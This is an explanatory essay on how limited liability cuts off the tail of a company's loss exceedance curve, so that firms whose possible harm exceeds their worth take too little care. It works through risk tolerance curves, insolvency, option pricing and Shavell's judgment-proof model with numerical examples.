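# Limited liability and the part of the loss curve a company never bears

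## Loss curves, risk tolerance and limited liability

Limited liability is the rule in company law that a company's owners can lose only the money they put into it. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs an activity that could, in a very bad year, do $10 trillion of harm to other people. The owners would lose $100 billion, the same as if the harm were $100 billion, and the victims or the state would bear the other $9.9 trillion. A graph of the company's own possible losses therefore ends at $100 billion, and a company that sets its safety standards by that graph ignores 99 percent of the harm in the worst case.

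The argument applies to any company that could cause harm exceeding its own worth, whether it ships oil, makes chemicals or trains advanced AI systems. The argument draws on two graphs from risk management and a few rules of company and bankruptcy law.

### The loss exceedance curve

A loss exceedance curve shows the probability that a year's losses will exceed a given amount, with the amount on the horizontal axis and the probability on the vertical axis. In *The Failure of Risk Management and How to Fix It*, a consultant's talk on risk measurement, Hubbard (2024) reads from such a curve that a company has about a 40 percent chance of losing more than $10 million in a year and about a 10 percent chance of losing more than $200 million. The curve never rises from left to right, because any year with losses above $200 million also has losses above $10 million.

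The historical record of rare, large losses is usually too short to give these probabilities, so analysts estimate them by simulation. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on cyber risk, describes a common method. Experts list the events that could happen and give each one a yearly probability and a cost range that they are 90 percent confident is right. A computer then simulates one year by drawing a random number for each event to determine whether it happens, assigning a cost to each event that does, and adding up the costs. After many simulated years, the analyst plots the fraction of years in which the total loss exceeded each amount.

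*Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) gives an example of a simulation with four years, whose total losses are 100, 0, 800 and 100. The loss curve shows the share of years with losses above each amount. It starts at 75 percent because three of the four years lost more than 0. It falls to 25 percent at 100, since only one year lost more than that, and to zero at 800. The 800 comes from two events in the same year, of 500 and 300. Insurers sometimes plot only the largest single event of each year, which would put that year at 500, but the yearly total matters more for whether a company can pay its debts.

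Commercial models work the same way but simulate many more years. Verisk's *Exceedance probability curve*, a page of documentation for insurers, describes a run of 10,000 simulated years in which the worst year marks the loss with a yearly probability of 0.01 percent. A run of that length can hardly measure a one-in-a-million loss, and no run of any length will include an event that the experts left off their list. The right-hand end of the curve is therefore the least trustworthy part. Rougier (2016), in *Notes on Risk Assessment, I*, writes that experts struggle to foresee all the harm that would follow from very large losses, because of a lack of precedents and failures of imagination.

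### Why the area is the expected loss

The area under the curve equals the expected yearly loss, meaning the average over a great many years. One way to see this is to take the loss one dollar at a time. In Homer and Li's example, each of the first 100 dollars is lost in three years out of four, and so costs 75 cents a year on average. Each of the next 700 dollars is lost in one year out of four, and costs 25 cents. The sum is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 700 = 250, which is also the plain average of 100, 0, 800 and 100. In general, if T is the year's total loss,

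E(T) = ∫₀^∞ Pr(T > t) dt,

where the left side is the expected loss and the right side is the area under the curve. Each stretch of the horizontal axis thus contributes its own slice of the expected loss, and anyone who ends the graph early throws away the slices to the right.

Analysts often draw loss curves on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the loss by ten. The visible area under the curve then no longer corresponds to the expected loss, which matters for catastrophes. The distance from $100 billion to $10 trillion looks the same as the distance from $1 billion to $100 billion, though it covers a hundred times as many dollars.

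The area can also be infinite. Clark (2013), in *A Note on the Upper-Truncated Pareto Distribution*, fitted a Pareto distribution, a formula that actuaries use where very large losses are rare but not negligible, to the 21 earthquakes between 1900 and 2011 that killed at least 20,000 people. The fitted curve fell so slowly that the average death toll was infinite. Clark therefore set a ceiling, which he estimated at about 437,000 deaths, and this brought the average down to about 89,000. When a curve falls slowly, the choice of ceiling can greatly change the average. In one of his calculations for insured losses of at least 1 million, raising the largest possible loss from 10 million to 1 billion raised the average from 2.8 million to 13.9 million. With a faster-falling curve, the same change raised it only from 1.84 million to 2.05 million. A few very unlikely outcomes can therefore account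 for most of the expected loss or almost none of it, and there may not be enough data to tell which.

### The risk tolerance curve

Two risks with the same expected loss can deserve very different levels of concern. A 10 percent chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion both cost $1 million a year on average, but most companies would survive losing $10 million and none would survive losing $1 trillion. Rougier is confident that, for any single number used to sum up a loss curve, he could construct two curves that share that number but leave a typical client strongly preferring one of them.

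Risk managers therefore compare whole curves. A risk tolerance curve, drawn on the same axes as the loss curve, gives for each loss x the highest yearly probability R(x) of losing more than x that someone will accept. If L(x) is the actual yearly probability of losing more than x, then L(x) should not exceed R(x) for any x, which means the loss curve should never rise above the tolerance curve.

Suppose a board will accept up to a 50 percent chance of losing more than $10 million in a year, and up to a 5 percent chance of losing more than $200 million. Hubbard's example company has a 40 percent chance of exceeding the first amount, which is within the board's tolerance, but a 10 percent chance of exceeding the second, which is not. It has to reduce the larger risk, because its margin on small losses does not offset it. Hubbard's chart shows the tolerance curve, which he calls "risk appetite",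 together with two loss curves, one for the company without any safety measures and one for the risk that remains with them. Mullins's *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation* describes a working model of the same comparison, built from a spreadsheet by Hubbard and his co-author Richard Seiersen.

Many organizations check only one or two points on the loss curve instead of the whole curve. The founder of AIR, a company that models catastrophes for insurers, wrote in the trade magazine Carrier Management that most insurers' formal statements of risk tolerance rest on the "100-year" and "250-year" losses. The model estimates a 1 percent chance that losses in any one year will exceed the first amount and a 0.4 percent chance that they will exceed the second. An insurer that states its tolerance only at those two points has set no formal limit on rarer, larger losses.

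The test also depends on whose losses are plotted on the horizontal axis. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Risk Analysis Results*, part of a manual for software used on dams and levees, describes a loss exceedance plot with a dotted line marking the Corps' tolerable risk limit. Its worked example counts deaths from the failure of the structure, wherever they occur. The sample system has an 8.8 in a million chance of failing each year, and a failure would kill about 131 more people than the same flood would without one. That is an expected 0.0012 deaths a year, slightly over the limit of 0.001.

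Companies typically base their loss curves and risk tolerance on their own finances. *From Measurement to Management* (Freund, 2024), written by the chief risk officer of a firm that sells cyber-risk products, defines the curve as the probability that the organization itself will suffer a loss of a given size. Freund derives the tolerance from revenue. For a company with revenue of $4.49 billion, he takes 0.1% and rounds it up to $5 million. Because the average loss is $8.56 million, he concludes that the company spends too little on security. If the company declines to spend more, Freund advises it to reconsider the threshold and choose a new one. That is reasonable when a company is risking its own money, but it would be an odd way to set the limit for a dam, because the people downstream have no say in the revision.

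### What owners can lose, and where victims stand

A company's equity is what remains of its assets after its debts, and it belongs to the shareholders. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) explain in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* that a person who pays $100 for stock risks only that $100. The company owes its victims the full damages that a court awards, but if its assets run out, the victims ordinarily cannot collect the rest from the shareholders. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay, though Easterbrook and Fischel describe this as rare and severe.

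Here, a company is insolvent when it owes more than it owns. The insolvency point is the size of harm beyond which the company cannot pay in full and its owners have nothing more to lose. If the $100 billion company has no debts and its assets would still fetch $100 billion after the accident, its insolvency point is $100 billion.

Most companies have debts, so the order of payment matters. A secured lender has first claim on particular assets, as a bank does on a mortgaged house. Accident victims usually have no such claim. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) describes the American rule, under which tort claimants, the people to whom a company owes damages for wrongful harm, are paid after secured creditors and share what is left with the general creditors in proportion to their claims. Shareholders are paid only after all of these creditors.

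A hypothetical small company has assets of $100 million, a secured loan of $40 million and unpaid suppliers' bills of $20 million, so its equity is $40 million. An accident leaves it owing $180 million in damages. The secured lender takes its $40 million, which leaves $60 million for the $200 million owed to victims and suppliers, or 30 cents on the dollar. The victims collect $54 million and lose $126 million. The suppliers lose $14 million. The owners lose their $40 million, and would have lost the same amount if the damages had been ten times as large.

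Borrowing lowers the loss at which a company becomes insolvent. If the owners of this company had earlier taken out another $30 million in secured loans and paid themselves the money as a dividend, the equity at risk would have been only $10 million, and the victims would have collected $27 million instead of $54 million. (Some legal systems let creditors challenge such payments.) Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that, for a given amount of capital in the firm, more debt means less exposure to liability, which gives owners of hazardous businesses a reason to borrow. They add that owners can also limit their liability by closing the company. American state law commonly lets claimants pursue former shareholders only up to the amount each received from the dissolution, and only for three to five years after it, while some hazards stay hidden for much longer.

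### Why the law limits liability

The standard defense of limited liability is that it lets strangers invest together without watching one another's wealth. If every shareholder were liable for all of a company's unpaid debts, creditors would go after the rich ones, so a rich investor would pay less for a share than a poor one. Each shareholder would also need to watch the others in case they hid their money or sold their shares to someone with none. Easterbrook and Fischel credit Halpern, Trebilcock and Turnbull with observing that shares would then have no single price, and an organized stock market could hardly function. They credit Henry Manne with the point that spreading savings over many companies would become dangerous, since any one failure could consume everything the investor owned. With limited liability, an investor can ignore who the other shareholders are, hold small stakes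 in a hundred companies, and leave the management to managers.

Someone still has to bear the losses that shareholders escape. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that lenders know the rule in advance and charge for it in the interest rate, and that companies would write limited liability into their contracts if the law did not provide it. This is persuasive for a bank, but a person who lives beside a chemical plant has no contract with the company and so no way to charge it for the risk. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that such involuntary creditors are not paid for the risk they bear, but they think companies' incentives to buy insurance keep that risk small.

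Hansmann and Kraakman reject the standard defense of limited liability for accident victims but keep it for lenders and others who deal with the company by contract. They propose that each shareholder owe unpaid damages in proportion to his or her holding. An owner of 1 percent of the stock would owe 1 percent of the shortfall regardless of the other owners' wealth, so shareholders would lose their main reason to watch one another. They do not claim to have proved that this rule would work better, because that depends on empirical questions the available evidence could not resolve, but they put the burden of proof on those who would keep limited liability for accidents. They thought the question timely because damages claims had for the first time become large enough to exceed the net worth of even very large corporations.

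## What insolvency does to the two curves

### Where the company's loss curve stops

Let H be the harm that a company's activity does to other people in a year, and let K be the company's insolvency point. Suppose for now that the company has no debts and that the courts hold it liable for all the harm it does. The company pays H if H is below K. Otherwise it pays K and has nothing left, so its loss is min(H, K).

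In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) built this limit into a mathematical model of accidents. In his example, someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability like one that brings $30,000. Every accident in the model does the same amount of harm, but the same reasoning applies to harms of different sizes. In *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, Simkovic (2018) imagines a nuclear plant operator that has $100 million in assets and cares only about profit. To that operator, a disaster that does $120 billion of damage is no worse than one that does $120 million.

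The activity therefore has two loss curves. The social loss curve, L(x), gives the yearly probability that harm exceeds x, whoever bears it. The firm loss curve gives the yearly probability that the company's own loss exceeds x. The company can lose more than x only if the harm exceeds x and x is less than K, so the firm loss curve is

L(x) for x below K, and 0 for x at or above K.

The two curves are the same up to K. At K, the firm loss curve drops straight to zero, and the height of the drop is the yearly chance of insolvency. The missing tail is the part of the social loss curve to the right of K.

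The firm loss curve ends at K rather than flattening there. The graph that flattens plots harm on the horizontal axis and the company's loss on the vertical axis. It rises dollar for dollar up to K and is level beyond it.

Any amount of harm splits into a part that the company pays and a part that it does not:

H = min(H, K) + max(H − K, 0).

If K is $100 billion and the harm is $250 billion, the two parts are $100 billion and $150 billion. Because the area under a loss curve is the expected loss, the yearly averages of the two parts are two areas under the same social loss curve:

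E[min(H, K)] = ∫₀^K L(x) dx, and E[max(H − K, 0)] = ∫_K^∞ L(x) dx.

The formula min(H, K) is best read as what a company would lose if the law made it pay for all the harm it caused until its money ran out. It leaves out reasons other than insolvency why a company's loss may differ from the harm. Simkovic, citing other work by Shavell, notes that victims may not find out who harmed them, may not sue, or may lose in court. He adds that the prospect of insolvency alone might persuade regulators, courts and plaintiffs to settle for less. In all these cases the company pays less than min(H, K), even when it could afford to pay for the harm. A company can also lose customers after an accident, in which case its owners lose more than the damages.

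Some such limit would exist even without limited liability, since nobody can pay more than they have. Hansmann and Kraakman consider a company whose single shareholder must pay whatever damages the company cannot, and they conclude that this only moves the limit to the point where the shareholder goes bankrupt too. Limited liability lowers the limit from everything the owners have to what they put into the company.

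### Owners' losses and victims' recovery

Once a company has debts, the most that its owners can lose differs from the most that its victims can collect. Let A be the company's assets, S its secured debt, U its unsecured debt and D the damages it owes. The owners lose the smaller of D and their equity, A − S − U. If the damages exceed the equity, the order of payment described earlier leaves the victims with

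(A − S) × D / (D + U).

The small company in the earlier example had equity of $40 million and, after paying its secured lender, $60 million for its victims and suppliers. Damages of $40 million would use up the equity exactly, and the victims would still collect in full. Raising the damages from $180 million to $1.8 billion would raise the victims' recovery only from $54 million to $59.3 million. The extra $5.3 million would come from the suppliers, whose share of the $60 million shrinks as the victims' claims grow.

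This company becomes insolvent when its losses exceed its $40 million of equity. The suppliers bear part of the cost of any harm above that point, so the missing tail includes some losses to people who chose to deal with the company. In a company without debts, the owners' limit and the victims' limit are the same.

Recoveries can be very low. Cambridge Judge Business School describes Manville, an asbestos company that set up a fund of more than $2 billion for its victims. Claims soon exhausted the fund. By 2019 successful claimants had received 5.1 percent of what they were owed, and shareholders did not have to pay the rest.

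The choice between book equity and market equity also matters. Book equity is the value of the company's assets in its accounts, minus its debts. Market equity is the total market price of its shares, which reflects the profits investors expect. Take a company without debts whose assets would sell for $20 billion piece by piece, but whose shares are worth $100 billion. Its owners have $100 billion to lose. If the business would survive the accident, a buyer might pay close to $100 billion for it, and the victims could collect from the proceeds. If the customers leave or a regulator shuts the business down, the victims have only $20 billion to share, even though the owners have lost $100 billion.

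A company's insolvency point can therefore be much lower after an accident than its earlier share price implied. In his example of the nuclear operator, Simkovic assumes that the business is worth little more as a going concern than its assets would sell for. If it is worth more, he writes, the operator becomes indifferent only when the damages exceed the larger of the two values.

A parent company can also put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. The parent then risks only the subsidiary's assets, unless a court "pierces the veil" and holds the parent liable. Hansmann and Kraakman cite research that found this was the main way tobacco and hazardous-waste companies shielded their assets. Philip Morris, for example, created a holding company so that the liabilities of one business would not reach the others.

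### The unpaid harm as an option

The missing tail can also be seen as something valuable that the owners receive. Suppose again that the company has no debts and is worth K before the accident. If the owners had to pay for all the harm, they would be left with K − H, which is negative when the harm exceeds K. With limited liability they are left with max(K − H, 0), and

max(K − H, 0) = (K − H) + max(H − K, 0).

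The last term is the payoff of a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price even if it is now worth less. Here the owners can give up the company at a price of zero when its value is negative. If we ignore interest and any allowance for risk, the option is worth its average payoff, which is the area of the missing tail.

Haldane (2011), in *Control rights (and wrongs)*, describes the owners' position as a call option. He draws on a model by the economist Robert Merton, in which the shares of a limited liability company are an option to buy its assets at a price equal to its liabilities. If the assets are worth more than the liabilities, the owners in effect pay the liabilities and keep the rest. Otherwise they give up the company and owe nothing more. The call and put descriptions are equivalent, but the put option shows more directly what the victims lose.

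Insurance regulation has a similar measure. An insurer that runs out of money leaves some claims unpaid, and actuaries call the average unpaid amount the expected policyholder deficit. Butsic (1994), in *Solvency Measurement for Property-Liability Risk-Based Capital Applications*, proposed using it to decide how much capital insurers must hold. He showed that its present value equals that of an option policyholders implicitly give the insurer. Unlike most accident victims, policyholders can ask a shaky insurer for a lower premium or buy from another one.

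In *Of Equitable Liability*, a working paper from April 2026, Valaquenta applies the idea to companies in general and calls costless limited liability a "zero-premium legal put". The option covers the harm for which the law would hold the company responsible, minus everything available to pay for it, including insurance and any statutory funds. It excludes harm to society that the law does not recognize.

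Simkovic also treats limited liability as free insurance that covers any risk without an upper limit, including risks that nobody understands yet. He doubts that a private insurer would sell such a policy at any price. As evidence that it is too cheap, he points out that nearly every business that knows about limited liability chooses it. But its popularity at a price of zero does not show that it costs victims much, since even the owners of a bookshop want it, and a bookshop is unlikely to do more harm than it can pay for. The value of the free insurance depends on how much of the activity's expected harm lies beyond K.

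An option of this kind is worth more when outcomes vary more. In Haldane's account, greater variability raises what the owners stand to gain and leaves the most they can lose unchanged. For the same average harm, the option is also worth more when the harm is rarer and larger. Suppose one project has a 1 percent yearly chance of doing $100 billion of harm, and another has a 0.01 percent yearly chance of doing $10 trillion. Both do $1 billion of harm a year on average, but the owners of a $100 billion company should expect to lose $1 billion a year from the first project and only $10 million a year from the second.

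### How much of the harm is missing

A numerical example shows what determines the size of the missing tail. A company has no debts and an insolvency point of $100 billion. In 99 years out of 100 its activity does no harm. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of harm above $1 billion, and for larger amounts the social loss curve is

L(x) = 0.01 × (1/x)^a,

where x is in billions of dollars. Harm cannot exceed $10 trillion, so any outcome that the formula would put above that amount counts as $10 trillion.

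The exponent a determines how quickly the likelihood of harm falls as the harm gets larger. If a is 2, harm above $100 billion is 10,000 times less likely than harm above $1 billion. If a is 1, it is 100 times less likely, and if a is 0.5, only 10 times. Statisticians say that curves with a low exponent have a thick tail.

For a = 0.5, the expected harm has three parts. The first billion dollars of harm has a 1 percent chance of occurring and so contributes $10 million a year. The stretch from $1 billion to $100 billion contributes

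0.01 × 2 × (√100 − √1) = 0.18,

or $180 million. The stretch from $100 billion to $10 trillion contributes

0.01 × 2 × (√10,000 − √100) = 1.8,

or $1.8 billion. The total is $1.99 billion a year, of which the company expects to pay $190 million. The table gives the results for all three exponents.

| Exponent a | Yearly chance of insolvency | Expected harm per year | Expected loss to the company | Missing tail | Missing share |
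|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $20 million | $19.9 million | $0.1 million | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | $102 million | $56 million | $46 million | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | $1.99 billion | $0.19 billion | $1.8 billion | 90% |

With a = 2, limited liability hardly matters, because the company pays for 99.5 percent of its expected harm. With a = 0.5, it pays for about a tenth. In the one year in a thousand when it becomes insolvent, the harm averages $1.9 trillion, but the victims collect only $100 billion.

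If the company were larger, worth $200 billion, the missing tail would fall by about half for a = 2, but only from $1.8 billion to $1.72 billion a year for a = 0.5, or from 90 to 86 percent of the total. If the company instead moved the activity into a subsidiary with $10 billion of its own, the missing share for a = 0.5 would rise to 97 percent.

The $10 trillion ceiling also matters when the tail is thick. With a = 0.5, a $1 trillion ceiling would lower the expected harm to $620 million a year and the missing share to 69 percent, while a $100 trillion ceiling would raise the missing share to 97 percent. The company's expected loss would be $190 million whichever ceiling applied. With a = 2, the missing share stays at or just below 0.5 percent under all three ceilings.

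The result also depends on how the ceiling is applied. Clark leaves losses above the limit out of the model instead of counting them at the limit. For an exponent of 0.5, Clark shows that the average loss is then the square root of the product of the smallest and largest losses. In the example, the average is $100 billion in each year with harm, or $1 billion a year overall. This is about half the earlier figure, but the missing share falls only to 82 percent.

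All the inputs, including the insolvency point, are illustrative. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses whether AI developers could pay damages of about $20 billion, and describes it as feasible for insurers to cover all or nearly all of that amount.

The exponent matters most, and it is hard to estimate. For the deadliest earthquakes since 1900, Clark got an exponent of 0.90 when he assumed no ceiling and 0.57 when he estimated one. In the example, these exponents would make the missing share 58 and 87 percent, respectively. Earthquake deaths can't tell us how much harm a company might do, but if more than a century of records leaves the exponent this uncertain, an estimate for a new technology with no catastrophes on record deserves much less confidence.

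### One limit on insolvency, or a limit for every harm

Insolvency levels off the company's risk tolerance as well as its losses. A board that thinks only of the company can set a limit on the chance of each loss below K, and a single limit on the chance of losing everything. Suppose it accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of insolvency each year. Harm of $100 billion, $1 trillion or $10 trillion would cost the owners the same, so that one limit applies to all three. If the horizontal axis shows harm to everyone, the company's tolerance curve is level from K onward. The level part adds no further test, because harm above $10 trillion can never be more likely than harm above $100 billion.

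Bank regulators use a limit of this form. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes how the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which drafts international rules for banks, set the capital that banks must hold against bad loans. The committee set the requirement so that losses would be expected to exceed a bank's capital on average once in a thousand years. It chose such a strict level partly to allow for errors in the banks' own estimates. It considered the loss of a bank's entire loan portfolio so unlikely that holding capital against it would be inefficient. A single limit is easier to defend for bad loans than for harm to outsiders, because a bank cannot lose more on its loans than it is owed.

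With a = 0.5, the example company has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm above $100 billion, so it barely passes its own test.

Now suppose that society accepts the same 1 in 1,000 chance of harm above $100 billion, but wants the chance to fall in proportion as the harm grows. Its tolerance curve is

R(x) = 0.001 × (100/x).

Society would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion of harm and a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 trillion. The actual chances are about 1 in 3,200, roughly three times too high, and 1 in 10,000, ten times too high. Below $100 billion, the activity is within society's tolerance. At $1 billion, for instance, society would accept a 10 percent chance and the actual chance is 1 percent. The activity therefore exceeds society's tolerance only in the missing tail, where the company's own test cannot detect the excess. The curves cross exactly at K, which is $100 billion, only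 because the example gives society and the company the same limit there.

A better measure of extreme losses would not solve the problem if the company applied it to its own losses. Banks have long relied on value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed only with a small, fixed probability. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* criticizes this measure for not reflecting how bad the worst cases are. A portfolio that earns a little in most years and very rarely suffers a huge loss can appear to have no risk. The paper compares value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst cases. In the example with a = 0.5, the average harm in the worst one year in a thousand is $1.9 trillion. The company's average loss in those years is $100 billion, the same as its value-at-risk.

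A tolerance that falls in proportion to harm is fairly lenient, since a tenfold increase in harm counts as no worse than a tenfold increase in probability. The Army Corps of Engineers' limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year for dams and levees works the same way. The example company with a = 1 meets such a limit, even though it would leave 45 percent of its expected harm unpaid. Its chance of doing $10 trillion of harm is 1 in a million, a tenth of the chance society would accept.

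A society more averse to catastrophe might want the accepted chance to fall with the square of the harm, so that harm ten times as large would have to be a hundred times less likely. It would then accept only a 1 in 10 million chance of $10 trillion of harm. The company with a = 1 would exceed that limit tenfold, while the company with a = 2 would still stay within the limit at every size of harm.

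## Why a firm takes too little care when it cannot pay

### Shavell's model

A company that will not bear losses beyond its assets has less reason to spend money on preventing them. Shavell worked out how much less in his 1986 model. A company, which he calls the injurer, chooses its level of care, x, which is the money or effort it puts into making an accident less likely. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care increases, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident always does the same amount of harm, h, and the victims can do nothing to prevent it.

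Society bears the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimizes

x + p(x)h.

At that level, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the injurer must pay for the harm however careful it was, but it cannot pay more than its assets, K. If K is less than h and the injurer cares only about its average costs, it minimizes

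x + p(x)K.

A company stops spending on care when the last dollar saves it one dollar in expected payments. If the possible harm, h, exceeds the company's assets, K, that dollar prevents h/K dollars of expected harm. For a company with $100 billion facing a possible harm of $2 trillion, h/K is 20, so the company stops when another dollar of care would still prevent almost $20 of expected harm.

A made-up example shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose the yearly chance of the $2 trillion accident is 1 in 1,000 without any care, and each $20 million a year spent on care halves that chance.

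| Yearly spending on care | Yearly chance of the accident | Saving to society from the last $20 million | Saving to the company from the last $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 1 in 2,000 | $1 billion | $50 million |
| $40 million | 1 in 4,000 | $500 million | $25 million |
| $60 million | 1 in 8,000 | $250 million | $12.5 million |
| $80 million | 1 in 16,000 | $125 million | $6.3 million |
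| $100 million | 1 in 32,000 | $63 million | $3.1 million |
| $120 million | 1 in 64,000 | $31 million | $1.6 million |
| $140 million | 1 in 128,000 | $16 million | $0.8 million |

Society would want the company to spend $120 million, but the company stops at $40 million because the next $20 million would save it only $12.5 million. The accident is therefore 16 times as likely as it should be.

Shavell proves that an injurer with assets below a certain level takes no care, and that above that level care rises with assets. In the example, a company with less than $40 billion in assets would spend nothing on care, because even the first $20 million would save it less than $20 million.

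### Negligence and the amount of activity

Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays damages only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell assumes that courts set the requirement at the best level for society, which in the example costs $120 million a year. A company that spends this much owes nothing after an accident, so it compares $120 million with the lowest expected cost of being negligent. The $100 billion company could spend $40 million and accept a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing everything, which costs it another $25 million a year on average. The total is $65 million, so the company ignores the requirement and takes the same care as it would under strict liability.

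A richer company has more to lose. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, give the asset level at which an injurer starts to comply:

K ≥ (x\* − x₀) / p(x₀),

where x\* is the care that the law requires and x₀ is the care that the injurer would take if it chose to be negligent. In the example, a company near the threshold would spend $80 million if it were negligent and face a 1 in 16,000 chance of an accident. The threshold is therefore $40 million × 16,000, or $640 billion. That is less than a third of the harm, and half of the $1.28 trillion that a company would need before it spent $120 million under strict liability.

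A negligence rule encourages more care than strict liability because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing, whereas under strict liability more care only makes a payment less likely. Shavell credits this point to J. S. Summers, whose 1983 article *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* analyzed it for injurers who are indifferent to risk and cannot buy liability insurance.

A negligence rule may still do little to prevent rare catastrophes. The threat of damages will not make a company spend more on care than it would expect to lose by doing nothing. For the $100 billion company, that limit is $100 million a year if the annual chance of an accident without care is 1 in 1,000, and only $10 million if it is 1 in 10,000. The rule therefore works only where proper care costs less than the expected loss. It also requires a court to know what proper care would have been, which is hard for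 a new technology.

Companies that cannot pay also undertake too much dangerous activity. Under strict liability, the $100 billion company goes ahead with any activity that earns it more than $65 million a year before the costs of care and accidents. At the level of care it takes, those costs come to $540 million a year for society, including $500 million in expected harm. The company would therefore go ahead with an activity worth $100 million a year, leaving society $440 million a year worse off on average.

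A negligence rule does not solve this problem, even for companies that can pay. A company with $3 trillion would spend the required $120 million on care and owe nothing after an accident. So it would go ahead with an activity worth $130 million, even though care and the remaining expected harm together cost $151 million.

### Two $50 million decisions

Shavell's model covers only care that makes an accident less likely. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest add care that makes it less severe. In their example, better navigation equipment lowers the chance of a shipwreck, while lifeboats reduce deaths if one happens. A company that cannot pay treats these two kinds of spending very differently, as two decisions by the $100 billion company show. The company has no debts and is strictly liable, and each measure would cost it $50 million a year.

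The first measure lowers the yearly chance of a $2 trillion harm by 1 in 10,000. It saves society

$2 trillion / 10,000 = $200 million a year.

The company would lose only $100 billion in the accident, so the measure would save it $10 million. That is less than the measure's price, so the company declines it, even though the measure is worth four times its price to society as a whole.

The second measure leaves the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 but reduces the harm from $2 trillion to $500 billion. It saves society

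$1.5 trillion / 10,000 = $150 million a year.

It saves the company nothing, because either amount of harm would bankrupt it. The company would decline this measure at any price above zero.

The first measure lowers the social loss curve at every amount below $2 trillion, including the part the company bears. The second lowers it only between $500 billion and $2 trillion, which is entirely in the missing tail, the part the company does not bear.

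A larger company would accept the first measure once its assets reached $500 billion. It would accept the second only once they reached $1 trillion, even though a company with $500 billion could pay for the reduced harm in full. A company with $900 billion would lose all its assets in the accident without the second measure and $500 billion with it. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, that $400 billion saving is worth $40 million a year, which is less than the measure's price. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find more generally that where care reduces only the size of the harm, an injurer takes either the proper amount or none, because partial measures that still leave it bankrupt gain it nothing.

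In practice, harms vary in size, and many precautions make harms of every size less likely. The company's share of the benefit from such a precaution equals its share of the expected harm. In the earlier example with the thickest tail (a = 0.5), a precaution that made every harm 10 percent less likely would save society $199 million a year and the company $19 million. With the thinnest tail (a = 2), it would save each about $2 million a year.

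Compulsory insurance could make a company pay premiums to cover harm that exceeds its assets. But in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that it tends to improve care only when the insurer can observe how careful the company is.

### When spending on care leaves less for victims

In Shavell's 1986 model, care is effort, which does not reduce the money available for damages. But much of the care companies take costs money, and a company that spends a dollar on safety has one dollar less to pay victims. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, shows that an injurer that might go bankrupt may then take either too much care or too little, and that a richer injurer does not always take more care than a poorer one.

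Limited assets act here as a subsidy for care. If the accident happens, the company loses everything, so the dollar it spent on safety would have gone to the victims anyway. The owners are a dollar poorer only if no accident happens, which makes the average cost of that dollar to them 1 − p. The company now minimizes

x + p(x)(K − x).

The company spends more on care than is best for society only if the share of the harm it could pay, after spending the best amount on care, is larger than the chance that no accident happens. If the chance of an accident is 30 percent, that threshold is 70 percent, so a company that could pay 80 percent of the harm spends too much and one that could pay 60 percent spends too little.

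For rare harms the subsidy almost disappears. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000, a company would take too much care only if it could pay more than 99.99 percent of the harm. The $100 billion company could pay only 5 percent of a $2 trillion harm. The subsidy would lower the cost of either $50 million measure by about $5,000, too little to change either decision. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also concludes that this subsidy, Beard's effect, cannot offset the judgment-proof problem for unlikely catastrophes.

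Dari Mattiacci and de Geest argue in a companion paper, *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, that the subsidy never leads to too much spending on measures that only reduce the size of the harm. A bankrupt company gains nothing from a smaller accident, so to its owners even a heavily subsidized dollar spent on these measures is wasted.

A company can also take too much care without any subsidy if it can choose separately how likely and how severe an accident will be. Suppose the $900 billion company declines the measure that would reduce the harm to $500 billion. An accident will then cost it $900 billion instead of $500 billion, so it has reason to spend more on prevention than would be worthwhile if it had taken the measure. Similarly, a shipping company without lifeboats may buy too much navigation equipment. Only companies that could pay for the reduced harm overspend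 in this way. The $100 billion company could not, so it spends too little on both preventing accidents and reducing their harm.

Which liability rule works better may also depend on whether care costs money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that when it does, an injurer that cannot pay in full takes more care under strict liability than under negligence. Shavell's model ranks the two rules the other way, so the case for negligence as a partial remedy is weaker than that model alone suggests.

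### Other reasons to be careful

In the model, a company cares only about its assets. Real companies and the people who run them have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, which could in principle lead them to take enough care.

Some of these reasons add a fixed loss to bankruptcy, while others grow with the harm. Suppose the people in charge would lose something worth B, on top of their equity, if the company failed. The first $50 million measure would then save them ($100 billion + B) / 10,000 a year, and they would accept it if B were at least $400 billion. No value of B would make them accept the second measure, because the company fails with or without it. They would accept it only if they had a reason to prefer a $500 billion harm to a $2 trillion one.

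*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners who lose their company also lose its future profits, a fixed cost. If accidents are the main threat to the company's survival, it may take more care than is best for society. If low profits are the main threat, it may take even less care than Shavell's model predicts, because spending on safety reduces profits. But if the $100 billion is the company's market value, it already includes these expected future profits.

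Much the same applies to reputation. Customers may avoid a company whose products hurt them, so the market rewards some kinds of safety even without the courts. This works less well when the victims are strangers to the company. A good reputation is also valuable mainly for the future profits it brings, which the owners lose anyway if the company goes bankrupt.

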